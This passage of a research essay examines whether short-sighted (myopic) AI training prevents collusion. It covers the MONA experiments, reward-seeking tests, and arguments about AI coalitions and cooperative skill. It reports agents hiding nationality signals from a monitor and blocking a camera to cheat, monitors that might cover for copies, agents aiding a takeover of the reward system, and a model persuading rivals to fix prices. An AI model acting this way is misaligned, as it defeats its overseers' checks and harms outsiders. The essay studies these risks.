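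With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. MONA did not need to detect the hidden signal, because it never rewarded the summary for the success of the later decision.

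In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could get both boxes into the hole and earn about twice as much. Blocking the camera brought no immediate reward, so only an agent that looked several steps ahead had a reason to do it. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon used in training, agents became more likely to block the camera.

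*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for neural-network agents from data the original researchers released. Heath also tried replacing the ideal approval with estimates from a model trained to recognize good and bad behavior.

| Training method | Cheated by blocking the camera | Behaved as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
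| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original research, and thinks insufficient training explains its poor performance.

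Approval can also bring the cheating back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality to the copy. Training still covered only one step, but the reward for that step now depended partly on another system's response. A short-sighted agent can therefore learn to coordinate with a partner if the partner's cooperation immediately increases the agent's reward.

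### Removing an incentive does not fix a character

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid long schemes. An agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that checks for the expected test cases and returns memorized answers. It might also take the first step of a longer scheme because that step happens to bring immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon does not always lead to higher long-term reward.

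They also note that a model may have a "character" that leads it to pursue schemes its reinforcement learning never encouraged. This matters more for the collusion-prevention view than the other limits. Their experiments measured what agents did in the tasks they were trained on, but a proposal to prevent secret bargains needs agents that stay short-sighted in new situations, where they could bargain with another agent and nobody is giving approval.

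A language model's character starts to form before reinforcement learning, when the model learns to predict text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why even this stage isn't entirely short-sighted. The model predicts one word or word fragment at a time, but training adjusts the computation behind each prediction to help with later ones as well. The model also has to think ahead to make some immediate predictions. To predict the next move in a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply.

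A model could think about the future without caring about it. Removing its ability to think ahead would probably make it less capable. In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, researchers prevented training from adjusting earlier computations for the benefit of later ones. They compared four such models with four normal ones, at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The change did little harm to the smallest model's performance, but the loss grew with model size. A developer who wants a capable short-sighted agent therefore has to change what it values without removing its ability to think ahead.

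### Models that seek reward

A model might learn to value reward itself. That could make it short-sighted, because the reward for a training episode usually depends only on what happens during that episode. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found signs that reinforcement learning pushes models toward seeking reward.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is responding to what it believes earns reward. In versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, this effect generally grew as training progressed. The late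 version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap between its two copies was 86 percentage points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

This test does not show how far ahead the models look. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek approval now to protect some later goal. Both kinds of model would follow the grader, but only the first is short-sighted. Someone could adapt the method to measure patience by teaching the two copies different beliefs about when a reward would arrive.

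Even a model that values reward for its own sake could have one of several horizons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that want reward for the whole episode, models that want only the reward that training credits to their current action, and models that want to remain in use. When training gives one reward at the end of an episode and credits it to every action, the first two kinds behave identically, so the developer can't tell from their behavior which one training has produced. MONA credits each action separately, so it favors the model that cares only about its current action, but it might also produce a mixture of other motives.

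How far developers could trust one AI to monitor another depends partly on what the monitor wants. If it wants only reward for its current episode, it has little reason to hide misbehavior by a copy of itself, because reporting it would probably earn more reward. A monitor that wants to remain in use has more reason to hide it, since a report might lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

### Does current training teach agents to defect?

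Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking agents less cooperative with their own copies, which would support the collusion-prevention view. Their argument applies to methods that make an action more likely when a higher reward follows it. If two copies of a model play the earlier prisoner's dilemma many times, and each cooperates at random half the time, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 and defecting earns 2.5, so training reinforces defection. The same happens even if the copies start out cooperating 99% of the time.

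A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes from this that reward-seeking agents should not collude if developers train them in similar enough situations with other agents. The plain learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiment fit this prediction. But the commenter adds that selecting whole agents, as population-based training does, might produce some collusion.

The result also depends on how developers assign rewards. If each copy receives the pair's total payoff, cooperating always adds 2 to its own reward, so the same training method teaches it to cooperate. Developers who want agents to work well in teams therefore have a reason to share rewards. The habit of cooperating might then carry over to other situations, as it may have when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

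Redwood Research accepts the theory that reinforcement learning selects for agents that don't return past favors, but doesn't trust this much as a protection. An agent that had seized control of the reward system could reward everyone who had helped it while giving up almost nothing. It would do so if it cared even slightly about them, or had a general habit of honoring deals that required little of it. Agents that expected this would have a reason to help it seize control, although each might still prefer to let the others take the risk.

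### Longer episodes and long-term goals

Training on longer tasks lengthens the span over which rewards count. Carlsmith considers month-long episodes, in which a model whose goal is reward within the episode could support an attempt to seize control of the reward system if that would increase its reward within the month. So agents with goals limited to the episode become more dangerous as episodes get longer.

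A month is still very different from the distant future. Carlsmith points out that no training process can directly punish a model for ignoring what happens in a trillion years. But training will penalize a model that sacrifices reward within an episode for the sake of the distant future, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month.

But he thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would get more practice reasoning about distant consequences and would understand them better, so such goals might form more easily. He also suspects that a model used to caring about the next month would be more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one used to caring about the next five minutes, but he calls this intuition hazy and doesn't know how to justify it.

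Training on short episodes can create long-term goals too. A company that wants an AI to increase its profits over the next year can't wait a year after every training attempt. It could instead reward the AI for each short piece of work that seems likely to raise those profits. Carlsmith thinks this might make the AI care about the long-term result itself, although it might learn only to please the evaluator.

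MONA's approval reward has a similar form. The overseer rewards each step according to how useful they expect it to be later. Training gives the agent no credit for actual later rewards, but the agent still practices choosing steps that serve the future. It could come to care about the overseer's approval, about its current action alone, or about the future results the overseer has in mind. Carlsmith adds that an evaluator who can't see the real consequences will also find it harder to distinguish good long-term goals from bad ones.

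Even people who favor short-sighted training disagree about how seriously to take this possibility. In an exchange about *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant expected ordinary reinforcement learning to reward only fairly short-term results, and so saw little reason for models to learn to seek power in secret. The other replied that training might also produce long-term desires by accident. The first agreed and said this was a reason to want MONA, but thought it justified only warning that long-term desires might arise, not predicting that they would.

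### What can change after training?

A model that is short-sighted after training may not stay that way, because the person writing its instructions can ask it to value later results, as Keppo and colleagues did with their pricing agents. Such an instruction might change how the model acts in only one job, though memory could make the change last longer.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a model trained for a short horizon could acquire a long-term goal. One copy might receive an unusually ambitious task, or conclude that reward has no clear meaning outside training and start to consider what else it might want. It might then adopt such a goal and write notes that other copies read. The goal has to arise only once if it can spread through shared memory or further training. Redwood Research compares this to a period in 2025 when the chatbot Grok often called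 itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, after an odd trait had spread from earlier outputs.

Long-term goals may also have an advantage when a model has several motives. Wanting to influence events in ten years gives a model a reason to preserve that goal and pass it on, whereas wanting reward on the current task gives it little reason to preserve that goal for future tasks. *Fitness-Seekers* therefore suggests that even a weak long-term goal could prevail once a model reflects on what it wants. This is speculative, and neither essay reports an experiment that tests it. But it identifies a weakness in methods that make an agent mostly short-sighted, because the small long-term motive that remains might matter most.

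A short-sighted model might also care only about the reward for its current action but not mind when that reward arrives. Another AI could ask it to overlook an attack and promise to reward that action after taking power, perhaps years later. The model would have a reason to accept if it believed the promise. To make such promises harder to keep, Redwood Research suggests that developers might avoid storing records of a monitor's work, so that nobody could later retrain the model on that decision, though the other AI might still find another way to reward it.

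Developers' efforts to remove bad behavior could also favor patience. A model that seeks immediate reward will often take an obvious chance to cheat, even if doing so reveals its motives. A more patient model will pass up the chance if getting caught would reduce its influence later. If developers keep discarding or retraining the models they catch, they may end up with one that is better at waiting. Redwood Research expects competition between companies to make this more likely, because a company that keeps finding bad motives may be tempted to train against the warning signs instead of delaying its product.

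## Would developers and their customers accept short-sighted agents?

A training method that reliably produced short-sighted agents would change little if companies refused to use it. These companies compete to sell agents that finish longer jobs. If an agent had to care about the far future to do a long job, the market would demand far-sighted agents, and s, the share of agents that stay short-sighted, would be close to zero.

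### How long a job can an agent finish?

The length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown quickly. METR's estimate was just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

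These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November set includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates. Equal ratios between time horizons also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

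Figures from real workplaces are far lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to find the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports that it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

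The kind of task probably explains much of the gap. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Real work is messier and often calls for judgment. METR has added some tasks like this, including one in which models design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, though those from the newest models came close, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

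Even so, demand for longer jobs is strong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers handing over longer tasks more often and running several agents at once, some of which start other agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. The heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These figures describe how people use agents, not how long training episodes are, but a company with that goal has an obvious reason to train agents on longer jobs and in teams.

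### A long job done in approved steps

Agents usually work faster than people, so a job that is long by METR's measure may not take an agent long. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour job in 8 hours. It might need to care about the result later that day, but not about anything next month.

An agent may not even need a stake in the whole job if it works in short steps and someone approves each one, as in MONA. This can work even for long tasks as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines them. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Such a job is hard to divide among workers who never talk to each other, but one agent,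 or a series of agents that pass on their notes, can still do it one step at a time.

However, the overseer's approvals have to be very accurate. Suppose a 40-hour job consists of 160 steps of 15 minutes each, and the agent gets a step right 80% of the time, which is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. The overseer approves every correct step and rejects 90% of faulty ones, and the agent repeats a rejected step until it passes. About 97.6% of approved steps are then correct (0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1)). If a single undetected fault ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.976^160, or about 2%.

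| Faulty steps the overseer catches | Approved steps that are correct | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 97.6% | 2% |
| 99% | 99.75% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 96% |

The assumption that one fault ruins everything is pessimistic, since later steps often expose earlier mistakes. But the example shows why a small difference in the overseer's skill could decide whether short-sighted agents are worth buying. Approving the agent's attempts, about 200 at a minute each, would take the overseer only a little over three hours, compared with 40 hours for someone who did the whole job.

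People already supervise agents closely. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Customers who expect to step in may not mind an agent that works toward the next approval. Still, stepping in once in an afternoon is much less work than approving every step.

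Approval works badly when nobody can tell whether a step was good until months later. An overseer can check that a repair makes a program run, but can't easily tell whether a research direction will be useful or whether a discount will make a customer loyal. Without later results to learn from, the overseer may not know how often they approve a mistake.

Training on results has trouble with these jobs too. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm or hard to define. Developers would probably have to reward agents based on someone's judgment instead, like the company in Carlsmith's example that can't wait a year to see its profits. METR's staff, for instance, could reject the AI-designed tests without waiting to see what research they led to. Short-horizon training may therefore be most competitive on very long jobs, where training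 on results is impractical, and least competitive on jobs that take hours or days and end in an automatic check. Agents have improved fastest on the second kind of job, which is a problem for the collusion-prevention view.

### Why developers might still prefer to reward results

An agent that learns from approval can do only what its overseer recognizes as useful. Training on results can reinforce a step that looked pointless or mistaken at the time, so it can teach a strategy that no overseer would have thought of. Training on results is also simpler to run, because the developer checks once at the end instead of judging every step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses nothing if approval is ideal, but they advise against using the method on today's systems.

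Competition makes even a moderate loss of performance a significant disadvantage. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a method that halved it would put a developer 3.6 months behind its rivals. A 10% cut would put it about two weeks behind, and a 90% cut would put it a year behind. Fithian's result means that these conversions can only show the rough scale of the delay. A company might accept a two-week delay for the sake of safety, but it would be much less likely to accept a year, particularly if customers could switch to a rival the same day.

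### The firm that deploys a short-lived agent

A firm that uses short-sighted agents still cares about its own long-term profit. Suppose it deploys a new trading agent every morning, and each agent cares only about that day's profit. An ordinary day yields a profit of 10. An agent can spend 1 on preparations that add 3 to the next day's profit, such as ordering stock that will arrive overnight.

A one-day agent has no reason to prepare for the next day. The benefit would go to its successor, which couldn't repay it and could take the benefit without preparing for the day after. If no agent prepares, the firm earns 1,000 over 100 days. If every agent prepares, the firm earns 9 on the first day and 12 on each of the others, for a total of 1,197. The firm therefore wants agents that prepare. It can instruct agents to prepare or reward them for doing so. It can also try several kinds of agent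 and keep the most profitable.

If the firm replaces one agent in a business where all the others prepare, a replacement that doesn't prepare earns 13 that day and one that does earns 12, so the selfish agent looks better. But if the firm runs each kind of agent for 100 days, the kind that prepares wins easily. Selection over longer periods had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. The firm can choose the winning agents without knowing or caring why they prepare.

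The firm could restore collusion in the same way. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997 per day, far above any threshold in the pricing examples. If it tells each day's agent to match the rival's price and never undercut first, a series of one-day agents can sustain a bargain for years. Only the firm needs to be patient, because the agents are following its instructions.

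This argument applies mainly to collusion that makes money for the firm. A firm has no similar reason to help its agents conspire against it. Firms might therefore be more willing to keep agents short-sighted to prevent AI coalitions than to prevent price-fixing. The main danger is that a firm might select patient agents because they do better work, and so end up with agents that also care about the distant future.

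### Tuning instructions for profit

A firm might also end up with collusive agents without asking for them. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when a language model rewrites pricing agents' instructions to increase profit. Two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set prices for rival products over 30 rounds. Each saw its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices. After the agents had traded in four markets, another model read the records and revised the strategic advice given to both agents. It did this three times. Tian told this model to keep the advice general and not to use it as a secret channel between the agents.

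Before any tuning, the agents already charged more than the competitive price, but their prices were unstable. After tuning, prices were steadier and the two sellers shared the profits more evenly. Each agent's profit also moved closer to what it would have earned under monopoly pricing, a statistically significant change between the first and last versions (p = 0.03). The pattern also held in four markets not used in the tuning.

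The revised advice was for agents to watch their price relative to the rival's, avoid ties, and "ratchet" their own price upward when the rival's rose. It never mentioned an agreement, but two sellers who follow the ratchet rule can both end up with high prices without either threatening the other. The final version also included advice to stop experimenting and make the most of what they had learned as the end of the game approached.

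Total profit did not rise significantly, which may be the most important result for the argument about commercial pressure. A firm that looked only at total profit would have had little reason to prefer the tuned instructions. The set-up also favored collusion, because both rivals received the same advice and the tuning aimed at their combined profit. Real competitors would each tune instructions for their own profit and might learn to exploit a rival that kept its price high, as some firms did in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

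Tian did not vary the agents' patience, but the study suggests how an instruction to ignore the future could disappear from a prompt. If patient agents earned more, a model that rewrote the prompt to increase profit would tend to remove the instruction, even if nobody at the firm decided to collude.

### Price-fixing in a simulated business

Agents in pricing experiments have little to do except set prices, but in Vending-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock and answers customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals in this version to agree on common prices. It was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize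 its bank balance, but the instructions did not suggest price-fixing.

The agent may have treated the business as a game in which such tactics were acceptable, and one model's behavior under forceful instructions can't show how common price-fixing would be among real businesses. But the case is relevant to the compromise of limiting an agent's preferences to its current job. The simulated year was a single job judged only by the final balance, so even an agent that cared about nothing beyond that job had a reason to fix prices. Limiting preferences to one job therefore prevents less collusion as customers give agents longer jobs.

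### Drexler's case for bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that developers would have good engineering reasons to build AI as a set of services, each with a bounded task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* compares this to how engineers build machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can. A translation service could similarly far surpass human translators without having any goal besides translation, such as improving itself. The model would stay fixed while people used it, and people would decide how to apply any AI research that other services did.

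If Drexler is right, developers would lose little by giving agents short horizons, because most products would never need long ones. A customer who wants a translation doesn't need a system that takes next year into account.

Slate Star Codex objects that some jobs, such as planning a defense against a nuclear attack, have too few past examples for narrow training and need broad common sense. Drexler replies that a system with broad knowledge can still be a service. The reviewer also suggests that agents might be easier to train than services. Finally, he argues that a service that hands its plans to people for review will be less effective than an agent that carries them out, so there will eventually be pressure to build the agent. Drexler disagrees with this last point, but the reviewer couldn't see why.

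Part of this picture has held up poorly since 2019. The leading products are general models that translate, write software and run other agents, and companies advertise how much these models can do without supervision. The part that matters most for horizons has held up better, because developers still mostly train a model, fix its weights and apply it to one job after another. Agents that keep memories between jobs weaken the separation between those jobs, as would models that keep learning while people use them. One reader who commented on the review expected financial trading programs to become agents first, because trading firms already let programs learn continuously and probably run several together.

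David Krueger, also commenting on the review, argued that developers have more control over a system's incentives than many people think, and that they could build one that doesn't care about influencing the world because it is myopic. He added that agent-like behavior might still emerge by accident, and his later experiment with short-sighted learners illustrated this possibility.

### A rule against long-term planners

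Competition matters less if a rule binds every developer. In April 2024, Michael Cohen and four co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed such a rule in the journal *Science*. Their article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, concerns "long-term planning agents", which produce plans and prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period.

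Cohen and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have reason to stop people from interfering with its rewards, and that safety tests can't rule this out. An agent that plans far ahead might recognize a test and behave well until it ended, and a test realistic enough to fool it could itself be dangerous. They therefore want governments to prohibit developers from building the most capable long-term planners. Regulators would identify dangerous projects partly by the resources they use, such as computing power, which developers would have to report. Less capable agents would remain legal.

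An inspector could use training records to check how far apart an action and the rewards credited to it can be, so a limit on the training horizon is enforceable, at least in principle. Those records don't reveal the preference horizon, so a developer could obey the limit and still produce an agent that cares about the distant future. Regulators would also have to decide how long the limit should be. A limit of one year would not rule out week-long projects, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, while a limit of one hour would forbid much of what companies now sell.

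Developers have since moved away from short-sighted agents. OpenAI's planned AI researcher would have to pursue goals over long projects, although the company wants it to work under human supervision. OpenAI does think governments should require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself, but this would be a disclosure requirement rather than a ban.

OpenAI's restrictions after the Hugging Face attack suggest how developers might respond to a binding rule. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it required stricter security for its Astra models, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by a further 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power Astra lost, so the total hardly fell. If regulators limited long training horizons, developers would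 probably move their computing power to whatever the rule still allowed. That would help if they used it to improve short-horizon methods, but would achieve little if they trained just below the limit.

### Measuring the loss from a short horizon

The most useful missing number is how much worse an agent performs on long jobs when it is trained to have a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments can't show this, because their language models worked on jobs of only two steps and their longer task took place on a small grid.

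A better experiment would train two copies of one leading model on the same jobs, ranging from 15 minutes to a week of human work, with equal computing power. One copy would get credit for final results, and the other only for its current step and an overseer's approval of that step. Researchers would then compare their success on new jobs of each length, taking into account the resources used for approvals. They should include some jobs that no program can score, since a comparison limited to automatic checks would favor training on results.

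A constant loss of a few percent at every task length would support the optimistic case, because many customers would hardly notice it and a rule requiring short-sighted agents would place little burden on developers. If the loss grew from 5% on one-hour jobs to 50% on week-long ones, short-sighted agents would become harder to sell as tasks got longer. Using an AI model as the overseer could change the result in either direction, because it would make approval much cheaper but the agent might learn to influence the overseer.

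The same experiment could vary how the developer chooses between finished agents. If the developer repeatedly kept the agents that earned the most over a simulated year, researchers could see whether agents trained for a short horizon began to prepare for their successors or to keep prices high with rivals. In a second version, each competing firm would tune its own agents for its own profit, which would remove the main feature of Tian's set-up that favoured collusion.

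## Is skill at cooperation mainly beneficial, or does it serve harm equally well?

Training agents to work in teams will probably make them better at dealing with other agents, no matter how far ahead they plan. Dafoe and colleagues call this skill *cooperative competence*. It includes understanding what others want and believe, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and building institutions such as reputation systems. A self-driving car needs some of this skill to cross a lane in heavy traffic, because another driver will make room only if the car can show that it will keep moving.

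Greater skill at cooperation could raise both the value of useful cooperation, B, and the expected harm from collusion and coalitions, H. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare overall. All three of their arguments depend on the increases being widely shared, but AI systems may well gain the skill faster than people.

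### Three arguments for the hypothesis

Cooperation makes the cooperators better off by definition. Any harm to outsiders is a side effect, and Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that the benefits will often outweigh this harm when most parties are getting better at cooperating. In the earlier example, two agents each gained 2 per round by cooperating, while an outsider gained 1 from shared maintenance but lost 5 from price-fixing.

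Suppose any two of three parties can strike a bargain that affects the third. If all three are skilled at cooperation, each takes part in two bargains and is the outsider in one. If only two have the skill, they strike one bargain and the third party is the outsider.

| Effect of a bargain on the outsider | All three have the skill: each party gets | Only two have it: each of them gets | Only two have it: the outsider gets |
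| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains 1 | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| Loses 3 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| Loses 5 | −1 | +2 | −5 |

In the middle row, everyone gains a little if all three have the skill, but the outsider loses heavily if only two do. In the last row, all three lose even when all have the skill, because each bargain harms the outsider more than it benefits the members. So the argument works only if bargains typically harm outsiders less than they benefit members, and if people are members often enough. If AI systems become much better at cooperating than people are, people will often be the outsiders.

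People might still share in the gains by having agents bargain for them, since a tenant with a good AI negotiator doesn't need to negotiate well. But the agent would have to be loyal to the tenant and about as good as the landlord's. Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems.

Agents that learn to cooperate may also get better at coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in coercive skill to largely cancel out, as they do when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. But gains in coercive skill don't cancel out if only one side trains. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, two equal players each have an expected score of 50%, which stays the same if both gain 200 points. If only one gains them, that player's expected score rises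 to 76%.

Dafoe and colleagues say this argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. They think destructive abilities often cancel out too, through deterrence, and point to nuclear powers' caution toward each other. But deterrence requires both sides to be able to retaliate, and people who had fallen far behind AI systems might not be able to.

Their last argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, as when single cells formed bodies or tribes formed cities and then states. Better cooperation should therefore favor large, inclusive groups. But a group can thrive at the expense of some of its members. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of some chains of bacteria in which about every tenth cell dies to supply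 the others with nitrogen. The next successful group might also not include people.

### Could AI systems cooperate and leave people out?

Hendrycks expects evolution to shape AI systems, with the most competitive ones spreading at the expense of the rest. He argues that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature would mostly lead AI systems to cooperate with each other. He is responding to people who hope that evolution would favor cooperative AIs because it has produced a lot of cooperation among living things.

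One of these mechanisms is reciprocity, which makes sense only while the other side has something to give. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might see as little to gain from cooperating with us. Another is kin selection, in which evolution favors helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Copies of a model share all their weights with each other and none with people. Hendrycks points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Competition between groups could also leave people out, because an all-AI group would outcompete a mixed one unless the people in it contributed something.

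His point about reciprocity may be too pessimistic, since comparative advantage could keep trade with people worthwhile long after AIs surpass them. People also still strongly influence which systems survive, and they could favor the helpful ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that depend partly on people to restore them after failures. It finds that for helpful behavior to spread, helpful systems need some advantage over unhelpful ones in addition to mutual benefit.

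A simplified version shows why. Suppose helping people costs a system 1, and being restored is worth 4. People try to restore only helpful systems, and they judge each system correctly with probability a. A helpful system then expects 4a − 1 and an unhelpful one 4(1 − a), so helping pays only if

4a − 1 > 4(1 − a), or a > 0.625.

The full model also has a minimum accuracy, below which selection favors no helpful behavior, even if the systems can't restore themselves. This makes understanding people look like a risky cooperative skill. An AI that understands people very well may be better at helping them, but also at seeming helpful, which would lower accuracy.

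### Promises, lies and punishments

Dafoe and colleagues themselves discuss three downsides of cooperative competence. It can harm people outside the group, as when bidders rig an auction or peer reviewers take payment for a favorable review. Developing it can also produce skill at coercion as a by-product. Finally, cooperation often relies on coercion or competition, which makes it hard to teach cooperation without teaching those too.

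Commitment is a good example of a skill that can either help or harm. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes two countries, A and B, that dispute a territory and both trust a simulator to predict how a war would go. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, A would win a war 70% of the time, and war would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 10 to B. If they instead let the simulator draw a winner at the same odds, A expects 70 and B expects 30. But the loser of the draw would rather fight than accept nothing, so this works only if both can commit in advance to honoring the result.

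The ability to commit also makes threats more effective. A could commit to going to war unless B accepts a draw that gives A an 89% chance of winning. B would accept, because an 11% chance of the territory is worth slightly more to it than war. Without that ability, A would be bluffing, since it prefers the fair draw (70) to war (50). B could similarly threaten war unless it gets a 49% chance, which would leave A with 51%. If both commit at once, their demands add up to 138%, so they go to war. The agenda calls the rush to commit first a *commitment race*, and it warns that research on credible commitment could make threats more common and more effective.

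Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favor cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. In the example, allowing only joint commitments would permit the fair draw and rule out A's threat. It would do less to protect outsiders, because a price-fixing agreement is also a joint commitment.

Understanding other minds can also serve harm. To cooperate with strangers, an agent has to recognize lies and make its own honest messages believable, and both skills help it learn to lie well. Knowing what a partner fears helps an agent reassure them or extort them. This overlap may have limits. A commenter on *Cooperative AI*, an introductory essay by a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member, suggests that the AI best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. Dafoe and colleagues hope to find tools that help honest agents more than dishonest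 ones, such as reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

Punishment supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and legal contracts work partly because each party accepts a penalty for breaking them. Agents that could never punish anyone would be easy to exploit. But a cartel can also punish a member that cuts its price, and a coalition could punish an agent that reports it to people. Training may make this worse. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups could be a valuable way to teach agents to cooperate, but it would probably also teach them to coerce.

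### How the field's emphasis has changed

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, has a policy of *differential progress*. It aims to advance skills that improve welfare in a wide range of settings faster than skills that are equally useful for deception or threats. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this approach in a March 2022 seminar in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series. They added that researchers would need a way to measure cooperative intelligence to know whether the approach was working.

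*Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, is more cautious than the 2020 agenda. It says that essentially every ability to influence others is dual-use, and advises researchers to advance such abilities very carefully until they are confident that they can align AI with people's aims. It recommends developing safety measures early and possibly delaying riskier work, just as it would have been better to have seat belts before fast cars, though it concedes that few people could have foreseen the need for them before the first crashes. It also advises researchers who are in doubt to consult safety-minded colleagues before publishing, because they often can't take back what they publish.

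This advice is hard to apply to commitment and understanding, which are central to cooperation but also among the most dangerous skills. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a Cooperative AI Foundation guide for grant applicants, still treats how far differential development is possible as an open question. The foundation has funded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop ways of measuring AI systems' coercive abilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation.

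Hammond and colleagues gave collusion a more prominent place in their 2025 report for the Foundation. They list it beside *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two of these three failures involve too little cooperation, so Hammond and colleagues have not simply adopted the collusion-prevention view. In a 2024 test described in one of the report's case studies, language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Today's models may do much better, but the test shows that a lack of cooperation can also be harmful.

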